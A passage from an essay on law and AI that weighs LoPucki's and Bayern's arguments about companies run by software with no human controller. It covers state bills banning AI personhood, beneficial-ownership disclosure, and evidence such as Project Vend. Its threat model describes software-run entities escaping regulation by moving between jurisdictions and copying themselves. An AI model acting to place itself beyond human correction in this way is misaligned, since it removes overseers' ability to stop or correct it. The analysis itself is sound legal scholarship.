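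Utah's wording supports a slightly stronger argument against such companies. A court is a government body, so someone might argue that it recognizes AI as a person when it hears a lawsuit from a company that AI controls. The more natural reading is that the court recognizes only the company. Still, in all four states, a judge inclined to agree with Scherer could cite the state's law as evidence of what the legislature wanted.

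Some lawmakers are specifically concerned about AI running companies. In Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026), the sponsors of the Tennessee law cited the appointment of AI-powered robots as chief executives. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would forbid AI to serve as an "officer, director, manager, or similar role" in any legal entity and would make any such appointment void. It would also bar AI from owning or controlling property. The bill's sponsor, Representative Claggett, wants courts to be able to say that "it is the human who transgressed, not some machine that somebody hid behind" (quoted in News From The States' *What's Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood*).

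The Ohio bill could defeat both of Bayern's methods. If a court decided that an operating agreement gives the software a role "similar" to a manager's, the software would lose its authority. A memberless LLC would then have nobody to act for it. Cross-ownership would not help, because each company's member would be equally unable to act.

But the bill has gaps. It covers systems that can simulate "humanlike cognitive functions", which may not describe a simple escrow program that checks delivery records. It also assigns assets associated with an AI system to the "person responsible" for developing, deploying or operating it, and it counts companies as persons. A court could pick the founder, who would then get back everything they had given up. It could equally pick Escrow LLC, which operates the program, and that would leave the arrangement unchanged. The bill does require owners to supervise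 AI systems that could affect people's welfare or property, which a company with no people in it would struggle to do.

The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* page still showed the bill in committee in spring 2026. The Missouri House of Representatives' *AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act* contains a similar ban on AI managers, and AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* describes a comparable bill in Wisconsin. Oklahoma's House passed a bill on AI consciousness 94 to 2 in March 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). In September, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reported on a proposal that would also prevent people from using AI to avoid criminal liability.

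Even a strict law in Ohio might not apply to a company formed in Virginia. An Ohio court would usually treat the question of who may manage a company as an internal affair and apply Virginia law. But the bill refers to "any" corporation, partnership or other legal entity, and the court might read this as a public policy that overrides the usual rule. If it did, Escrow LLC could lose its ability to do business in Ohio while remaining a valid company in Virginia.

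## Why did LoPucki think such companies dangerous, and can they be regulated?

LoPucki thought that control of a company would make dangerous software more dangerous, and that governments had built a system of company law that left them unable to respond. His argument has five premises:

1. Software without a company can take little part in lawful business. Control of a company gives it an identity with which to hold wealth and trade.
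2. A company with no human in control is more ruthless than one with a human in control, harder to deter and easier to copy.
3. Those qualities are worth most in crime, so algorithmic entities will do best there.
4. People will create such entities once the technology allows it.
5. Governments can neither prevent this nor control the results.

LoPucki concludes that algorithmic entities greatly increase whatever danger AI already poses. He bases his view of that existing danger on the opinions of Elon Musk, Bill Gates, Stephen Hawking and others, and on a survey of 170 AI experts in which 31 percent expected human-level AI to turn out badly for humanity.

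### What a company adds

A program that locks people's files and demands a ransom in bitcoins can commit the crime and collect the money without a company. But LoPucki points out that without one it could not lease a building, open a bank account or sue a supplier. It could pose as a human, but the false identity could always be discovered, and business partners would eventually expect to meet the person. Forming a company, however, is legal, and nobody is surprised when different people speak for it at different times.

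Bayern could accept most of this, since he also wanted to give software a usable legal identity. It is less convincing as an account of how AI might threaten human survival, because a system capable of that could presumably find a person to sign a lease for it and would not need a legal identity of its own.

### The willing collaborator

Bayern made a similar point in *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law*. He saw "few systematic downsides" to memberless companies, because software could already do almost as much with "a single willing collaborator that is already a legal person". Companies already own most AI programs, as IBM owned Watson. If the people in charge of a company do whatever its program recommends, the company behaves just like an algorithmic entity. Bayern therefore favored letting people experiment. He thought waiting for legislation would be too slow and refusing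 all recognition too restrictive.

LoPucki replied that there are things almost any human controller would refuse to do. Software has no sympathy unless someone programs it in, so it could do things that even an unscrupulous person would reject. A human controller can also go to prison, and friends and colleagues can apply pressure well before that, while an algorithmic entity risks only its resources. Software is also easy to copy, whereas a person who wants more companies under separate control has to recruit more people, any of whom might be unreliable.

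Bayern and LoPucki are comparing different things. Bayern imagines a collaborator who goes along with whatever the software decides, while LoPucki imagines a controller who pays attention and has some scruples. Bayern seems to be right that if an owner never checks what the program does, the owner's conscience makes no difference, and the company can be as ruthless as one with no owner.

A company with an owner, even an inattentive one, is easier to deter than a company without one. The owner can lose the business, and so has a reason to pay attention when a regulator writes. A court can also order the owner to rewrite the operating agreement or switch the program off. Once the founder has left Escrow LLC, a court can act only against the company, its assets and whoever hosts its servers. Having an owner is a limited advantage, because owners are not generally liable for an LLC's debts and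 prosecutors may struggle to prove that an inattentive owner intended a crime.

Threats can still influence how an algorithmic entity acts. LoPucki says that nobody could deter it from its goals, but he distinguishes those from the means it uses to pursue them. A program that aims only at profit and can predict fines has a reason to avoid fraud that would probably lead to them, but one that its founder built to cause harm does not.

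Removing the owner adds some risk, but less than LoPucki suggests. Much of the danger he describes comes from letting software act unsupervised, which companies with owners can do too.

### Why crime?

LoPucki lists three advantages that algorithmic entities have over businesses run by humans: they react faster, they lose no knowledge when staff leave, and nobody can meaningfully punish them. An ordinary company that uses the same software has the first two advantages as well. Only the freedom from punishment depends on having no human in charge, and it is most valuable to a business that expects to be punished. His most lurid example, taken from a magazine article on Bitcoin enthusiasts, is an entity that matches customers with hired killers.

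This argument about comparative advantage is reasonable, but it leaves out that criminals usually want money. A founder who gives up the company also gives up its profits. LoPucki suggests that the founder could program the company to send the surplus back, but those payments would give investigators a trail. The argument works better for founders with other motives. LoPucki mentions terrorists, people who want to control their descendants after death, and people who are simply curious, like those who write computer viruses for no gain.

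### Three obstacles to control

The number of available legal forms is one obstacle to regulation. LoPucki estimates that founders can choose among thousands of entity types in hundreds of states and countries, and he thinks software could control most of them. A ban that covered only LLCs, or only one country, would leave many alternatives.

A company can change the law that governs it without moving its operations, by moving its registration to another jurisdiction or changing into another type of entity. An algorithmic entity could also copy itself into a company elsewhere and dissolve the original. LoPucki imagines ten jurisdictions that are each 90 percent likely to ban algorithmic entities. If an entity had a copy in each, one copy would survive on average. The chance that at least one survived would be about 65 percent if the ten decisions were independent. Legislatures often imitate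 each other, as the nearly identical American bills on AI personhood show, so the true chance might be lower. But a government that earns fees from registrations has a reason to keep allowing algorithmic entities when others ban them.

Changing the governing law protects a company's internal arrangements, but not its property. If the vending-machine company moves its registration abroad, officials can still seize its machines in the railway station. A business that exists only online has much less that officials could seize.

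The last obstacle is that governments often do not know who controls the companies they register. An investigator may be looking for the beneficial owner, the human who ultimately owns or controls an entity. But companies can own other companies through several countries, and the chain may lead to a place that keeps no record. LoPucki wrote in 2018 that Delaware's registry held the names of people who handled the paperwork, none of whom had to know who the beneficial owner was.

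His best evidence on this came from experiments by the political scientist J.C. Sharman and colleagues. They sent 7,462 requests for anonymous companies to 3,773 company-formation firms in 181 countries. Almost half did not ask for government-issued photo identification, and 22 percent required no identity documents at all. American firms had the worst record in the world on asking for certified identification.

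A firm that doesn't ask for identification by email might still ask for it before filing the papers. But in an earlier, smaller test, Sharman actually bought two companies. That test also suggests that banks were harder to get past than the firms that form companies. Of 54 firms he approached, 17 would form a company without independent proof of his identity, but only two of those would also supply an anonymous bank account. For a business that needs a bank, the bank may be a better place to check than the company registry, though a business that uses only bitcoins avoids that check.

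### Four reforms and the market for charters

LoPucki thought that controlling algorithmic entities would take four changes in the law:

- Governments would regulate advanced AI directly, by requiring certain features in the programs and verifying that developers had installed them.
- They would prohibit algorithms from controlling legal entities.
- Every entity would have to disclose its beneficial owners.
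- Countries would automate their cooperation in tracing money, so that they could follow it across borders in real time.

Disclosure matters because the international definition of a beneficial owner assumes that a human ultimately owns or controls every company. An algorithmic entity would have to report that it had no such person or file a false name. Investigators interviewed for a World Bank study said that people who lend their names to criminals usually confess when the police come. Disclosure would therefore help even if nobody checked the forms on arrival, although LoPucki wanted governments to check them.

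He expected charter competition to defeat these reforms. Governments earn money by registering companies, and a company can register almost anywhere and operate almost anywhere else. Registrations brought in more than a quarter of Delaware's revenue in the mid-2000s. If a legislature adds restrictions, it loses registrations to places without them, and the companies continue operating under those places' laws. He also expected resistance from criminals, privacy advocates and people who support charter competition on principle. He suggested that profitable algorithmic entities might pay for political campaigns against the reforms, since American companies have a constitutional right to spend money on elections.

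Many scholars regard this competition as a strength. In 1993 the Yale law professor Roberta Romano called it the "genius of American corporate law", because it makes states responsive to what investors want. LoPucki answers that investors choose to join a company, but the victims of its crimes do not. Company law also determines who can hide behind a company, which affects everyone who deals with it. This is a good answer to a defense that considers only shareholders and managers, but it does not show that reform is impossible, which he sometimes claims.

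Bayern had written that legislatures could "easily amend the LLC acts" if they disliked memberless companies. LoPucki objected that Bayern did not say what the amendment would be, and that founders would go elsewhere. Bayern later moved closer to LoPucki's view. In *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, he still held that legislatures with enough will could repeal the relevant provisions "in due course", but he also argued that a single permissive state would be enough. In *A Q&A with Shawn Bayern, author of 'Autonomous Organizations'* (2021), he said that these structures would be "very hard to prevent even if regulators wanted to do so", because there are so many jurisdictions and methods.

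These positions are compatible. Any one legislature can easily change its own statute, but getting all of them to do so is hard. By 2021 Bayern and LoPucki largely agreed that prevention would be difficult, but disagreed about whether it was needed.

### The ownership law that had a one percent chance

LoPucki's main example of failed reform was the Corporate Transparency Act, a bill in Congress. The 2017 version would have made states collect each beneficial owner's name, address and passport or driver's license number, without requiring them to verify any of it. He thought even this bill was unlikely to pass, and cited a 2016 estimate that a predecessor bill had a 1 percent chance.

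Congress passed the Act less than three years after his article appeared. It became law on January 1, 2021, as part of a larger package against money laundering, according to *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision* (2026) from the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the part of the US Treasury that administers the Act. The Act required companies to report their owners to a Treasury database, whereas the 2017 bill would have had them report to the states. That change weakened charter competition within the United States, because no state could attract customers by requiring less information about owners.

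In March 2025, FinCEN (2025) issued an interim rule that ended the requirement for American companies by redefining a "reporting company" as one formed under foreign law and registered to do business in the United States. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) announced the final version on August 11, 2026, and said that FinCEN would delete the information Americans had already reported. Foreign companies covered by the rule still have to report their foreign owners. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, called the old requirement a burden on "millions of law-abiding business owners".

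Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued in late October 2026 to overturn both rules. Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN's Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* (2026) explains their argument that FinCEN rewrote a law only Congress can change. The states also asked the court to stop the deletion in the meantime. American companies remain exempt while the case continues. Oregon, which is leading the lawsuit, says the exemption covers 99.9 percent of businesses, according to its Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Challenges Trump Administration's Gift to Fraudsters and Tax Cheats* (2026). The Act itself is still in force, and the Supreme Court has declined to hear two cases against it, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Hear Corporate Transparency Act Challenges*.

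LoPucki was too pessimistic about whether the Act would pass, but the result in late 2026 is close to what he expected. Escrow LLC, formed in Virginia, would not have to tell the Treasury that it had no human owner. His explanation fits less well, because he expected governments that sell charters to block disclosure, whereas a federal agency removed the requirement and a group of states is trying to restore it. Opponents do publicly argue, as he described in 2018, that disclosure burdens ordinary businesses.

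LoPucki noted that European Union countries had begun to require disclosure. New York passed its own LLC Transparency Act, the first state law of this kind. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) reports that the act is now in effect but narrower than its drafters intended.

### Can software run a business?

These concerns matter little unless software can keep a company going, and in 2018 the evidence that it could was thin. LoPucki pointed out that programs could beat the best humans at chess, Go and *Jeopardy!*, and reported that most commentators thought equally sophisticated programs could run profitable businesses. But games have fixed rules and a clear winner, unlike business, so these programs showed very little about whether software could deal with suppliers, complaints and customers who lie. It was already plausible that software could run a narrow service such as algorithmic escrow, which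 requires much less.

Anthropic tested something close to Bayern's vending-machine example in 2025. In *Project Vend*, the company and its partner Andon Labs let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers, while Andon Labs staff did the physical work. The shop lost money. The model sold metal cubes for less than they cost, let employees talk it into discounts, and for a time told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. In a second phase, reported that December, newer models did much better and mostly stopped losing money, though staff could still talk them into bad ideas.

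Neither phase involved an algorithmic entity, because humans set up the shop and could correct or stop the program at any time. Most of the customers were Anthropic employees, who were unusually keen to trick the program but had no serious reason to rob it. A company with no one to correct it would face people who had a serious reason to rob it.

Progress since then has been fast. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent then succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2. These agents did not run businesses or own anything, and a client had already decided what each project was, which is often the hard part of running a company. But a company whose software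 can do that much paid work needs to hire far fewer people.

LoPucki's premise about capability therefore looks much stronger in late 2026 than it did when he wrote. His prediction that people would launch algorithmic entities once they could has less support. There seems to be no documented case of a company that meets his definition, in which software makes every decision and no human can change it. Perhaps few founders want to give away a business that works. Or such companies may exist unnoticed, since an American LLC does not have to tell the federal government who controls it.
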